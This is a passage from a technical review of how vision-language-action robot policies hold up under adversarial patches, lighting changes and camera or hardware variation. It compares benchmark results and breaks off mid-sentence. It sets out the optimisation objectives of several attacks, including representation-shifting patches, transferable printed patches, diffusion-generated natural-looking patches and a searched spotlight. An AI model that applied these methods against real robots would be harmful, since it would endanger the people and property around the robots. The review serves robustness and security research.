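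Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attack an earlier stage. Before a VLA model chooses an action, its image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, one for each small region. Their patch tries to change these vectors as much as possible, and also to change how they line up with the words of the instruction. For $N$ region vectors $p_i$ and $M$ word vectors $w_j$, the second aim is to maximise

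$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl|\cos(p_i, w_j) - \cos(p'_i, w_j)\bigr|$$

where $p'_i$ is the region's vector with the patch in view. If the region that shows the cup has a similarity of 0.8 to the word "cup" and the patch lowers it to 0.3, that pair adds 0.5 to the sum. The attacker needs the encoder's weights but not the rest of the model, and need not know what kind of arm it controls.

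With this access, the two older action attacks made OpenVLA fail 97.4% of the time in the LIBERO simulator, and the representation attack made it fail 100% of the time. Attacking representations is more useful when the attacker has no access to the victim model and must build the patch on another model, called a surrogate.

*When Robots Obey the Patch* gives a mathematical reason to expect such patches to transfer. Suppose that the victim's internal features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix $A$ plus a remainder. A patch that shifts the surrogate's features by $\Delta z$ then shifts the victim's by $\Delta g$, with

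$$\lVert \Delta g \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2 - \varepsilon$$

The number $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale a vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the patch can change the remainder. If the factor is 0.5, the remainder can change by at most 2 and the shift is 10, the victim's features must move by at least 3. If the factor is near zero, the bound doesn't guarantee any movement. A linear fit explained about 65% of the variance in the victim's features, leaving a sizeable remainder. A large shift in features also need not make a task fail. The bound therefore makes transfer plausible but doesn't predict how much to expect.

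In simulation, a patch optimised on OpenVLA cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 98.25% to 5.75%. It cut the average success rate from 97% to 43.5% across four versions that their developers had tuned separately for each task suite. All of these versions are derived from OpenVLA. The success rate of π0, which has a different architecture and training data, fell only from 92% to 86%. That drop may be no larger than any patch would cause, since Xu and colleagues found that random noise raised π0's failure rate by about five points in their own set-up.

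*One Patch, Many Policies* provides better evidence for transfer between policies. The attacker optimised the patch on FastWAM, a policy that also predicts how the scene will change. This required FastWAM's weights and the simulator's camera and depth data. One of the other policies attacked was LaWAM, which is of the same kind, and the attacker used neither its weights nor its outputs. LaWAM succeeded in 99% of LIBERO episodes without a patch, 92.25% with a random patch and 36.75% with the optimised one. In the same test, it succeeded in 56% of episodes under DRIFT, an existing patch attack, and 81% under the patch method from *When Robots Obey the Patch*.

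Transfer matters to the argument from rarity. Few people may have the skill and model access to optimise a patch, but one of them could share the image with many others who have only a printer. The shared patch could affect every robot that runs a similar policy, whereas a dark kitchen affects only the robot in it. The weak result on π0 limits this concern.

### Printed patches on real arms

A simulated patch has no creases, glare or printing errors. The label "physical" in *When Robots Obey the Patch* can mislead, because those results come from patches that were optimised on images of real robots but tested in a simulator. The paper also reports a test on a real arm, which covered three tasks with three repeats each. The robot failed every time with the patch in view, but the test had no control patch.

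Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. (They are not the Wang and Han who published the 2024 attacks.) They object that earlier attackers could optimise a patch over a complete run of the robot, which a real attacker would seldom see. Their attacker sees only the first few frames, then uses one fixed patch for the rest of the run. The patch is optimised to shift the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to cause sharp turns of the robot's hand. This requires information from inside the model, such as its attention maps, so the attack is not black-box.

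Wang and colleagues printed the patch at 18 cm by 18 cm and fixed it to a rigid support in the workspace of a real arm running OpenVLA, roughly facing the overhead camera. They ran 50 trials of each task with the patch and 50 without. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between two bowls fell from 58% to 8%. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not test a blank or random print, so part of the drop may come from having any board of that size in the workspace.

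Their simulation results are harder to interpret. With 30 frames, the patch made OpenVLA fail in 81% of episodes on average. They define this score as the failure rate under attack, which would include ordinary failures. Yet they report a score of only 12% for an older attack, limited to ten frames, on LIBERO's long tasks, where OpenVLA fails about 46% of the time without any attack. Either the score excludes some ordinary failures or the policy behaved very differently without an attack in their tests. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, these scores are not comparable with other papers' failure rates.

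*Hidden in Plain Sight* also reports tests of printed patches on a real Franka arm with one fixed camera, and describes the behaviours the patches caused as controllable and repeatable.

### How much harm comes from the pattern

An unoptimised patch in the same place can separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of having a patch there. Three of the works on robot arms allow this comparison in LIBERO. The figures are failure rates averaged over its four suites:

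| Work and policy | What the attacker has | No patch | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA | Encoder weights | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| Xu and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT | Encoder weights | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| Xu and colleagues, π0 | Encoder weights | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| *One Patch, Many Policies*, FastWAM | Full weights | 4.5% | 37.8% | 67.5% |
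| *One Patch, Many Policies*, LaWAM | Weights of another policy | 1.0% | 7.8% | 63.3% |
| *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenVLA | Predicted actions only | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |

The pattern accounts for most of the added failures in every row except FastWAM's, where a random patch caused about half of them. On LIBERO's Spatial suite, FastWAM succeeded in 55% of episodes with a random patch and in 49% and 58% with two optimised ones, so optimisation made almost no difference there. The patch is a 25 cm sheet under the bowl that the robot has to pick up, and it evidently causes failures whatever its colours.

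The noise patch also harmed OpenVLA much more in the tests by Xu and colleagues than in the 2024 attacks, where the failure rate with noise was only 28.3%. Both teams used noise squares of the same size, but the difference is probably due to position. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches may sometimes cover important objects, while the 2024 protocol chooses positions that avoid this. A random patch is therefore a fair control only if it is placed exactly where the optimised patch was.

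The rows for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have another limitation. These policies use a second camera on the robot's wrist, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera's image its own patch. A single printed sheet could not show different patterns to the two cameras, so these figures describe an attack on images more than one that somebody could print. *One Patch, Many Policies* uses a patch that is the same object in both views.

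### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Calling patches contrived suggests that they look strange. *Hidden in Plain Sight* makes patches that look like natural images, using a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a plausible picture in many small steps. The method starts from an ordinary picture, partly covers it with noise and lets the model clean it up again. At each step it nudges the picture towards one that makes the robot take the attacker's chosen action. It also mixes in some of the picture that would have emerged without any attack:

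$$z^{\text{mix}} = (1 - \alpha)\,z^{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,z^{\text{clean}}$$

Here $z$ is the diffusion model's internal code for the picture. A larger $\alpha$ keeps the result closer to the original, which limits the attack. An attacker who has the policy's weights can compute the direction of each nudge. Otherwise, the attacker tries many slightly different pictures and moves towards those whose predicted actions come closest to the target.

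OpenVLA failed in 100% of episodes under the white-box version of the attack and in 86.0% under the black-box version. With an older attack, adapted to work without access to the model's weights, it failed in 42.3%, hardly more than the 39.5% with an ordinary, unoptimised picture.

A natural-looking patch may seem ordinary to the robot's owner, but the exact arrangement of colours that causes failure would still practically never arise by chance, as the gap between 39.5% and 86.0% suggests. The argument against including patches in accident statistics therefore still holds. But natural-looking patches raise $q$, the share of errands under attack, because an owner who would remove a square of coloured noise from her table might leave a picture of flowers there for months.

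OpenVLA's 39.5% failure rate is also evidence about ordinary conditions, because pictures do end up on tables. This one raised the failure rate by 16 points with no attacker involved.

Chen and colleagues make their patches less conspicuous by optimising their opacity as well as their colours, so that part of the object shows through. But their navigation simulator cannot draw transparent materials, so the agent faced a more visible patch than they intended. They leave it to future work to test whether people would notice a printed patch.

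The evidence that patches can steer arms is weaker than a 100% success rate suggests. The attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* is meant to make the robot perform a chosen action, but the paper's table gives a 23.5% "attack success rate" with no patch. That is OpenVLA's ordinary failure rate, so the score counts failed tasks, whether or not the arm did what the attacker wanted. *One Patch, Many Policies* reports more limited control, in which the attacker places the patch under whichever object the robot is meant to fail to handle. If a patch only makes the robot drop or miss an object, each failure does no more harm than one caused by poor light, and the objection that such patches are rare is much stronger.

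### Weaknesses that sampling would miss

LaWAM shows that testing with random patches can be misleading. The policy succeeded 92.25% of the time with random patches, so a tester who tried only those might call it robust, but an optimised patch cut success to 36.75%. Trying more random patches would hardly help, because none is likely to match the optimised pattern.

Finding this failure is enough to justify the search on security grounds, but for a robot that nobody attacks, the failure matters only if the same weakness also causes trouble in ordinary scenes. Xu and colleagues propose a weakness that might. They noticed that the patches they optimised against OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 all looked somewhat like a robot arm. They hypothesise that the encoders rely too much on the arm's appearance because it fills a large part of nearly every training image. π0 resisted the patches best, which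 fits the hypothesis because its developers had trained it on wrist-camera images from the start, giving it more varied views. However, the three policies differ in many other ways.

The patch in *When Robots Obey the Patch* does not resemble a gripper and still transferred well within the OpenVLA family, so a patch doesn't have to look like a robot arm to work. If looking like one does help, the reflection of the robot's own arm in an oven door might also confuse it, as might a second robot working nearby. A tester could check this without an optimiser by replacing the patch with an ordinary photograph of a robot arm.

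## The case for graded variation with no attacker

In a graded test, the tester changes one ordinary factor, such as camera tilt, in fixed steps, runs the same tasks at each step and reports the success rate as a curve. An engineer deciding how firmly to bolt down a robot's camera can use that curve to see how far the camera can tilt before the robot starts missing cups. An adversarial patch, or a light level found by searching for failures, can show that the robot sometimes fails, but not how much tilt is too much.

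Write $s(v)$ for the success rate after a change of size $v$, and $\tau$ for the lowest rate the buyer will accept. The robot's tolerance is the largest tested step before success first drops below $\tau$:

$$v^{*} = \max\{\,v_k : s(v_j) \ge \tau \ \text{for all } j \le k\,\}$$

If the robot succeeds 95% of the time with the camera tilted by 2°, 90% at 5° and 70% at 10°, its tolerance at $\tau$ = 80% is 5°, and a bracket that holds the camera to within 5° is good enough. It doesn't matter whether a careless owner or a hostile visitor tilted the camera. The curve also gives the failure probabilities $f(c)$ that an owner needs to predict how many errands will fail in her home.

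### Tolerances in degrees and centimetres

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RIG*, ran this kind of test on the robot's hardware. They kept LIBERO's tasks fixed and varied eleven properties of the set-up, including the position and angle of the cameras, the calibration between camera and arm, the rate of motor commands, the height of the table and the wear on the gripper's pads, but not the lighting. Each property had five levels. For example, they twisted the scene camera by 2°, 5°, 10°, 15° or 25°. They tested nine models, with 500 episodes per condition and 881,500 in total.

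Across the eight models that ran every task suite, success fell from 93.2% with no change to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at the five levels of variation. The effect differed greatly between factors. At the middle level, success averaged 44.8% when the scene camera moved to a new position and 93.1% when the arm's reported position was noisy.

The tolerances of individual models are more useful to a buyer. These are for $\tau$ = 80%:

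| Model | Success with no change | Scene camera twisted | Scene camera moved around the table | Robot's base moved | Table raised or lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 15° | 10° | 5 cm | 7 cm |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.6% | 5° | 10° | 2 cm | 4 cm |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 2° | under 5° | 10 cm | 2 cm |
| NORA | 83.8% | under 2° | under 5° | 1 cm | 2 cm |

The first three models score almost equally on the standard tasks, but those scores don't show that X-VLA tolerates twice as large a shift of its base as π0.5 and only about a seventh as much camera twist. X-VLA might suit a buyer whose robot often gets pushed out of place, but it would be a poor choice for a robot with a flimsy camera bracket.

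The entries are approximate because the steps are coarse and several tolerances, including X-VLA's 10 cm, depend on a success rate within two percentage points of the threshold. Each set of 500 episodes covers only ten tasks, and episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. When Cui and colleagues allowed for this, the 95% interval for success at the middle level ran from 74.2% to 78.9%, about twelve times wider than if every episode were independent. All the tests used one simulated arm.

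### How the curve falls

An engineer can use the shape of the curve to see what to fix. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that patched the television) tested seven models under 22 changes to the images, the instruction, the arm's reported state, its commands and the scene, each at three strengths. The models succeeded in 79% to 97% of unchanged episodes and, on average, in 39.68% to 62.68% of changed ones. Covering part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to an average of 32.7% of the models' normal rate.

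Under motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success at the mildest strength, 28.6% at the middle one and 2.2% at the strongest. A faster shutter would probably help, since any reduction in blur recovers some of the loss. With just one distracting clause in the instruction, the same model kept only 0.5% of its normal success, so cutting three such clauses to one would not help.

Some of these losses may not come from the changes themselves. In *LIBERO-RIG*, noise of up to 5 cm and 8° in the arm's reported position left the success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 almost unchanged. In *LIBERO-MOR*, noise of 1 to 5 cm and 5° to 15° reduced the success rate of every model, including those two, to between 29% and 51% of normal. The larger rotations can hardly explain the drop for OpenVLA-OFT, because Cui and colleagues also completely corrupted the arm's reported position on one task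 suite and saw no loss with that model.

Another model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its normal success at all three strengths of blur. Because the loss did not grow with the strength of the blur, it might come from some other difference between the blurred and normal runs. Running the blurred set-up with the strength at zero would show whether it does.

### The seven factors of LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), varies seven factors, including lighting. They started from 40 LIBERO tasks and generated 2,000 altered candidate tasks for each factor, 14,000 in total. They then removed those that all or most of their models could solve, balanced the rest across subtypes of each factor, and kept 10,030. The success rates below are averages over their ten models on the candidate tasks, calculated from the published scores. On the unaltered tasks, the models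 average 90.6%.

| Factor | What changes | Tasks kept | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position and angle of the scene camera | 1,599 | 28.5% |
| Robot's starting state | initial joint angles of the arm | 1,550 | 30.5% |
| Sensor noise | blur, fog and distortion in the image | 1,601 | 50.8% |
| Object layout | extra objects, or the target in a new place | 1,525 | 60.9% |
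| Light | colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 1,142 | 61.0% |
| Instruction | wording | 1,537 | 65.3% |
| Background | textures of walls and work surfaces | 1,076 | 67.5% |

Four of the ten models are versions of OpenVLA-OFT, so the averages give extra weight to that design. They still show that moving the camera or changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance far more than changing the light, at least over the ranges that Fei and colleagues chose.

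The benchmark also sorts tasks into five difficulty levels by how many of four chosen models solved them. All four solved the tasks at level 1, three solved those at level 2, and so on down to level 5, which none solved. The group's combined success rate is therefore 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% at the five levels for every factor. The levels may help researchers compare new models, but they don't measure the size of a change, so an owner can't use them to work out how far she can dim the lamp.

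Newer models have almost closed the gap on lighting. Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, trained a deliberately simple model on several benchmarks at once. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, tested a model called ABot-M0, which they had trained only on standard LIBERO. Their success rates on the final 10,030 tasks stand here beside those of two older models:

| Model | No change | Light | Camera | Robot's starting state | All seven factors |
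|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 8.1% | 0.8% | 3.5% | 15.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% | 31.9% | 69.6% |
| StarVLA-α | 97.8% | 97.8% | 52.5% | 64.3% | 79.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 96.75% | 94.92% | 65.67% | 60.77% | 80.03% |

Lighting changes did not measurably lower StarVLA-α's score and lowered ABot-M0's by about two points, while camera changes lowered their scores by 45 and 31 points. A version of StarVLA-α trained on LIBERO alone scored 95.8% under lighting changes and 48.7% under camera changes, so the broader training explains little of this pattern. An engineer using one of these models should spend money on the camera mount before the lamps. Ma and colleagues caution that task difficulty varies between factors, and they ran each task only once.

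A high score can also mean that the policy ignores the input that changed. NORA passes every wrist-camera test in *LIBERO-RIG* because it never uses the wrist camera. OpenVLA-OFT looked robust to reworded instructions, but when Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, its success on LIBERO's Object suite hardly changed. When they named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the arm kept picking up the original object. The cup-fetching robot would score perfectly on reworded requests if it always fetched the same cup, and the fault would appear only when its owner asked for a different object, such as a plate.

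### Where lighting ranks

Earlier studies disagreed about how much lighting changes affect robots. Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) found lighting among the most damaging factors in *The Colosseum*, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, found it among the easier ones on a real robot. Both tested older policies, so their rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The newer simulated results are closer to Xie and colleagues' ranking. In *LIBERO-MOR*, too, π0.5 kept 76.8% of its normal success when either brightness or shadow changed, compared with 34.4% under motion blur.

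Both studies could be right despite their disagreement, because a ranking depends on the robot's cameras. Fei and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that has no wrist camera, and found that lighting changes lowered the score by 11.3 points with the wrist camera and 27.1 points without it. They suggest that the wrist camera's close view changes less with the light. When they blacked out the scene camera to test how much the wrist view contributes, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of episodes. With both cameras blacked out, success was close to zero. A real camera also adjusts its exposure, so lighting changes might do less harm on a real robot than in a simulator.

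The range of light matters at least as much. Random light made OpenVLA fail on 95.6% of the *LIBERO-Plus* candidate tasks, while searched light in *Eva-VLA* made it fail on only 63.0%, although its failure rate with no change was the same in both tests. *Eva-VLA* varied only a bright spot, while *LIBERO-Plus* can also change the colour of the light, such as to red, which is hardly more ordinary in a kitchen than a patch on the table. The term "random light" is therefore not very informative without the range, since a tester who samples from a wide enough range can cause more failures than one who searches a narrow range.

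Which tasks are selected also affects the ranking. The average lighting score rose from 61.0% on the candidate tasks to 67.1% on the final set, and all ten models scored higher, even though removing the lighting tasks that most models solved should have lowered the average. The balancing step probably removed many hard lighting tasks along with the easy ones. The camera average fell from 28.5% to 26.1%, as expected. The gap between camera and lighting is too large for the choice of tasks to reverse their order, but lighting, layout and instructions are close enough that a different selection could easily reorder them.

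### Comparing a tilted camera with a dim lamp

Any ranking of factors compares unlike quantities. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their levels share no common scale, so level 3 for the camera need not be as severe as level 3 for the table. Even with the scales fixed, the most harmful factor in their tests depends on how far each one is varied. It is camera position at level 3, a slow command rate at level 4 and a miscalibrated arm at level 5.

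A tester could make the scales comparable by tying them to how often changes of each size occur. Suppose a manufacturer measured a hundred installed robots over a year. For both the camera and the base, level 3 could then stand for the shift that one robot in ten exceeds. If that were 3° for the camera and 4 cm for the base, OpenVLA-OFT's 5° camera tolerance would be sufficient, but its 2 cm base tolerance would not. None of the three benchmarks sets its levels this way, and Cui and colleagues say that their small steps do not represent measured drift on real robots.

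The same information would help with overall scores. *LIBERO-MOR* gives each of its 22 changes equal weight, and *LIBERO-Plus* weights each factor by the number of tasks that remained after its selection. Neither weighting reflects how often each change occurs in a particular kitchen. A robot owner whose camera never moves but whose lamp is often off can ignore the total and use the lighting score.

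### Combinations and rare failures

Testing one factor at a time makes it clear which change caused a failure, but on a dark evening the robot's camera may also be slightly loose. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

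$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

The gap $\Delta$ is zero if each change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. In the single-factor tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time with no change, 85.8% under lighting changes and 76.7% under sensor noise. If the two acted independently, it would succeed in 0.858 × 0.767 / 0.971, or 67.8%, of episodes with both. A negative $\Delta$ means that its actual success rate is lower than this estimate. The measured gaps were consistently negative, so an engineer who multiplies single-factor results will overestimate its success rate under both changes.

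Earlier results also conflict on this point. In *The Colosseum*, applying many changes together hurt performance far more than applying them one at a time, but Xie and colleagues found that most pairs were no harder than the harder of the two factors alone. If the pair in the example followed that pattern, success would be 76.7% instead of 67.8%. Factors may interact differently in different policies, so a tester can't assume either pattern without trying some combinations.

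A tester can't try every combination of hardware changes. Eleven factors, each with five levels or no change, give $6^{11}$, or about 363 million, set-ups. At 500 episodes per set-up, even a fast simulator could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

Sampling also tends to miss rare failures. Suppose the robot always fails under a condition that occurs once in a thousand episodes, perhaps low sun hitting a steel sink. A test of 500 random episodes has a 61% chance ($0.999^{500}$) of never encountering it. If the condition occurs once, the failure will look like any of the 15 or so others that a robot with a 97% success rate would produce in 500 episodes. A finer scale for brightness wouldn't help if the cause is a particular angle of light on a particular object.

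The searches in *Eva-VLA* use an optimiser to look for such conditions, but they need many rollouts and therefore a simulator. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, propose a less demanding method for real robots. They use a generative image editor to change the lighting, add objects or alter the background in images that the robot recorded in normal conditions. A detector fitted to the policy then estimates how unusual each edited image is for that policy, and they use these estimates to predict the policy's success rate without moving the robot.

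One method edits recorded camera views to predict how often a robot will succeed under changed conditions. In more than 500 trials on real hardware across twelve such conditions, the predicted and measured success rates differed by slightly less than 19 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to identify a condition that might halve the robot's success, but not to tell 80% from 90%, so an engineer would still need a graded test to find how much change the robot tolerates. Combinations are easy to screen because an image editor can apply two changes as easily as one. But because the method examines recorded views, it can't show whether the robot would recover a step later or drift further off course. It also covers only the conditions somebody thinks to request, such as low sun on a steel sink.

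## Does simulated lighting match what a robot's camera sees?

A robot's policy receives only the pixel values its camera produces, and a camera in a dark room will usually collect more light until the picture looks normal again. Lighting changes are worth testing because lamps often dim, but if a tester darkens a simulated picture as much as the lamp dims, the policy may be failing on images that no real camera would have produced in that room.

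### From the lamp to the pixels

Light leaves the lamp, and each surface reflects part of it towards the lens, which passes some of it to the sensor. The sensor collects it for a set time. The camera's electronics then amplify the signal, balance the colours and compress the result into a small range of pixel values. In simplified form, the value of colour channel $c$ (red, green or blue) at pixel $x$ is

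$$y_c(x) = T\bigl(w_c \, g \, t \, a \; \rho_c(x)\, L_c(x)\bigr)$$

$L_c(x)$ is the light of colour $c$ falling on the surface, and $\rho_c(x)$ is the share reflected towards the camera. The lens admits a fraction $a$ of the reflected light, the exposure lasts for a time $t$, and $g$ is the gain. The white-balance factor $w_c$ corrects the colour, and the tone curve $T$ brightens dark values and cuts off at pure white. Automatic exposure sets $t$ and $g$ to keep the overall brightness near a target. Automatic white balance sets the three values of $w_c$ so that a white cup looks roughly white even under a yellow bulb.

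If the light falls to a tenth everywhere and the camera raises $g\,t$ tenfold, the pixel values stay the same, apart from extra noise or motion blur. But the camera applies the same $g$ and $t$ to the whole picture, so it can't undo a change that affects only part of the scene. It also needs time to react. *Bracketing Shows the Way* (2026) explains that many exposure controls on robots rely on images the camera has already recorded, which causes problems when the light changes quickly. Steady dim light is therefore an easier test for a real camera than a sudden drop in light.

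Simulators often leave out some of these steps. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022) points out that testers who use off-the-shelf game engines often overlook the processing that follows the sensor. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists early versions of MuJoCo, the physics engine behind LIBERO, among the platforms with simplified rendering and an idealised lens. In their lamp attack, Li and colleagues model the agent's view with an equation that has no term for the camera's exposure.

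Elmquist and colleagues measured which omissions matter by comparing how a traffic-cone detector responded to real and simulated images of the same lab. Adding noise or softening edges made little difference, but colour mattered more. The real camera's white balance was off, and when a detector was trained on correctly balanced simulated images, its performance on simulated images was a much worse predictor of its performance on real ones. Matching the average brightness changed little, but the lab's normal ceiling lights were on, so this doesn't show how the image should change when those lights go out.

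Fixing a camera's settings does not make its images match simulated ones. In *SimWeaver* (2026), three cameras of the same model with fixed exposure, gain and white balance still recorded different colours, and the simulator's images were 7% to 10% brighter than theirs. Policies trained in that simulator failed every real trial on five tasks unless their training images had varied in brightness and colour. The comparison removed all of that variation at once, so the brightness gap may explain only a small part of the failures.

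### A large drop in room light that hardly reached the images

Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured what happens on a real robot. He trained four policies on the same 50 demonstrations with an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm. The robot had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, are VLA models, while ACT and Diffusion Policy learn from the demonstrations without a pretrained language model. Each policy made ten attempts at about 519 lux, close to the light level of the demonstrations, and ten at about 45 lux. (Lux measures the light falling on a surface.)

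| Policy | Successes at 519 lux | Successes at 45 lux |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Diffusion Policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| **All four** | **20 of 40** | **19 of 40** |

It would be easy to conclude that these policies work well in dim light. But the average brightness of the recorded images fell by only 3% on the camera in front of the robot and 19% on the wrist camera. Pixel values understate changes in light because of the tone curve, so Cowling converted them back with the usual exponent of 2.2:

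$$\left(\frac{155.9}{161.3}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.93 \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{130.4}{161.6}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.62$$

By this estimate, the front image received about 7% less light and the wrist image about 38% less, although the room light at both cameras had fallen more than tenfold. Both cameras were on automatic exposure, which most likely compensated for the darker room. None of the four policies received a dark image, so the experiment can't show whether they would tolerate one.

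Matching the room's lux level didn't ensure that the images matched either. The front camera's pictures at 519 lux were warmer than the training recordings and 47% more saturated, while those at 45 lux matched the training colours closely. Cowling therefore recommends reporting the camera's settings, comparing its images with the training recordings, and locking the exposure when testing the policy itself.

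The experiment is also too small to rule out a moderate drop in success rate. With ten attempts per policy in each lighting condition, a true drop from 70% to 40% would have reached statistical significance only about 12% of the time. Across all four policies, the success rate changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −23 to +19, so a ten-point drop is quite possible. SmolVLA succeeded so rarely in normal light that it had little room to get worse. Cowling accidentally ran Diffusion Policy's dim-light test twice. The policy succeeded in seven of ten attempts both times, but only six of the ten ball positions gave the same result in both runs.

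Cowling ran the two light levels on consecutive days and scored every attempt himself, knowing which condition it was. To dim the room, he switched off the lamps and screened the windows, which changed the colour and direction of the light as well as its strength. He read the camera settings only after the dim-light runs and did not repeat those runs with the exposure locked, so the role of automatic exposure is an inference from the images. The dimmer level was 45 lux, and the cup-fetching robot could meet far less light in a kitchen at night with the lamp off.

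Other tests on real arms also found fairly small effects. In *Event-VLA* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 70% of 40 trials in normal light and 57.5% of 40 in low light, a difference of five trials that could easily be chance. Jin et al. (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, found that lighting affected success less than any other factor they varied, while distracting objects affected it most. A success rate alone doesn't show whether the policy coped with a darker image or the camera brightened the image to compensate.

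### When the images really are dark

Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *E-VLA*, come close to the test with locked exposure that Cowling's experiment lacked. They ran SmolVLA on an SO-100, a similar low-cost arm, with a single wrist camera, fixed gain and a 10-millisecond exposure. The task was to pick up an object and put it in a cup, with partial credit for picking it up. They trained one version only in normal light, at 200 lux, and another at several levels between 40 and 200 lux:

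| Room light | Trained at 200 lux only | Trained at 40 to 200 lux |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 75 lux | 65% | 100% |
| 40 lux | 30% | 80% |
| 30 lux | 0% | 35% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% |

With the exposure locked, Zhai and colleagues found that success fell to 30% when the light was cut to a fifth of its training level. Cowling's cameras could adjust, and a much larger drop in light caused no detectable loss of success. The lux levels in the two experiments are not directly comparable, because the camera used by Zhai and colleagues has low gain and its pictures were rather dark even at 200 lux. The difference is still large enough to suggest that the cameras' ability to adjust accounts for much of Cowling's result.

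The table also shows two kinds of failure. At 40 lux the picture still contains enough information for the task, since a policy with more varied training succeeded 80% of the time. At 20 lux the picture is nearly black. Training in dimmer light didn't help, and π0.5, a larger model, also scored zero.

A longer exposure brightens the picture but also blurs anything that moves. When Zhai and colleagues lengthened the exposure and dimmed the light together, SmolVLA scored 100% at 100 milliseconds, 85% at 200, 40% at 300 and 0% at one second. None of its training images had been blurred. A test that only darkens the rendered picture is therefore likely to exaggerate the harm of moderately dim light, which a camera can correct, and to miss the blur when the camera needs a very long exposure.

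The same effect appears in simulation once a tester adds an adjustable camera. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RawVLA*, changed the light in LIBERO and converted each rendered image into an estimate of the raw sensor signal, since MuJoCo provides only finished 8-bit pictures. Of the five processing factors they tested, exposure affected the policies most. They then compared a fixed image processor with one that adjusts exposure, colour and tone as the robot works, leaving the policy unchanged. These are π0.5's success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites:

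| Simulated light | Fixed processor | Adaptive processor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.8% | 96.1% |
| Low | 59.6% | 89.2% |
| Extremely low | 3.6% | 38.7% |

With the fixed processor, low light lowered the success rate by 37 points, and the adaptive processor recovered about 30 of them. The adaptive processor does more than an ordinary camera's automatic exposure, because it also combines several frames to reduce noise, and Liu and colleagues trained it to keep the policy's actions correct. Even so, the 59.6% applies only to this policy with this camera processing, and a buyer whose robot has better processing could expect fewer failures.

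### A searched spotlight

Automatic exposure helps less when the light changes in only part of the scene or has a strong colour. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested such a change with an attack they call FLARE. The attacker can't access the policy's weights and controls a single spotlight aimed at the middle of the robot's workspace. Six numbers describe the spotlight: the hue, saturation and brightness of its colour, its intensity, its height and the width of its beam. The light can't change once in place, and the same setting has to work for every episode.

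The search scores each setting $\theta$ by how far it pushes the arm off course. If the hand is at $P_t$ in normal light and $P'_t$ under the spotlight, the score for episode $i$ is

$$L_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \lVert P_t - P'_t\rVert_2 \;+\; 2\,\lVert P_T - P'_T\rVert_2 \;+\; 5\,F_i$$

where $S$ is the maximum number of steps, $T$ is the last step and $F_i$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The search averages this score over episodes and tries 300 settings. It draws the first 50 at random and then uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a rough statistical model of the settings that have scored well so far and uses it to pick the next one. Since the final test uses one fixed setting for all 500 episodes in a suite, the attack gets no credit for retrying an episode until it fails, as the lamp attack by Li and colleagues could.

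Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA in simulation without varying the colours or brightness of its images. They also tested the public OpenVLA models, though only under searched spotlights. The success rates were:

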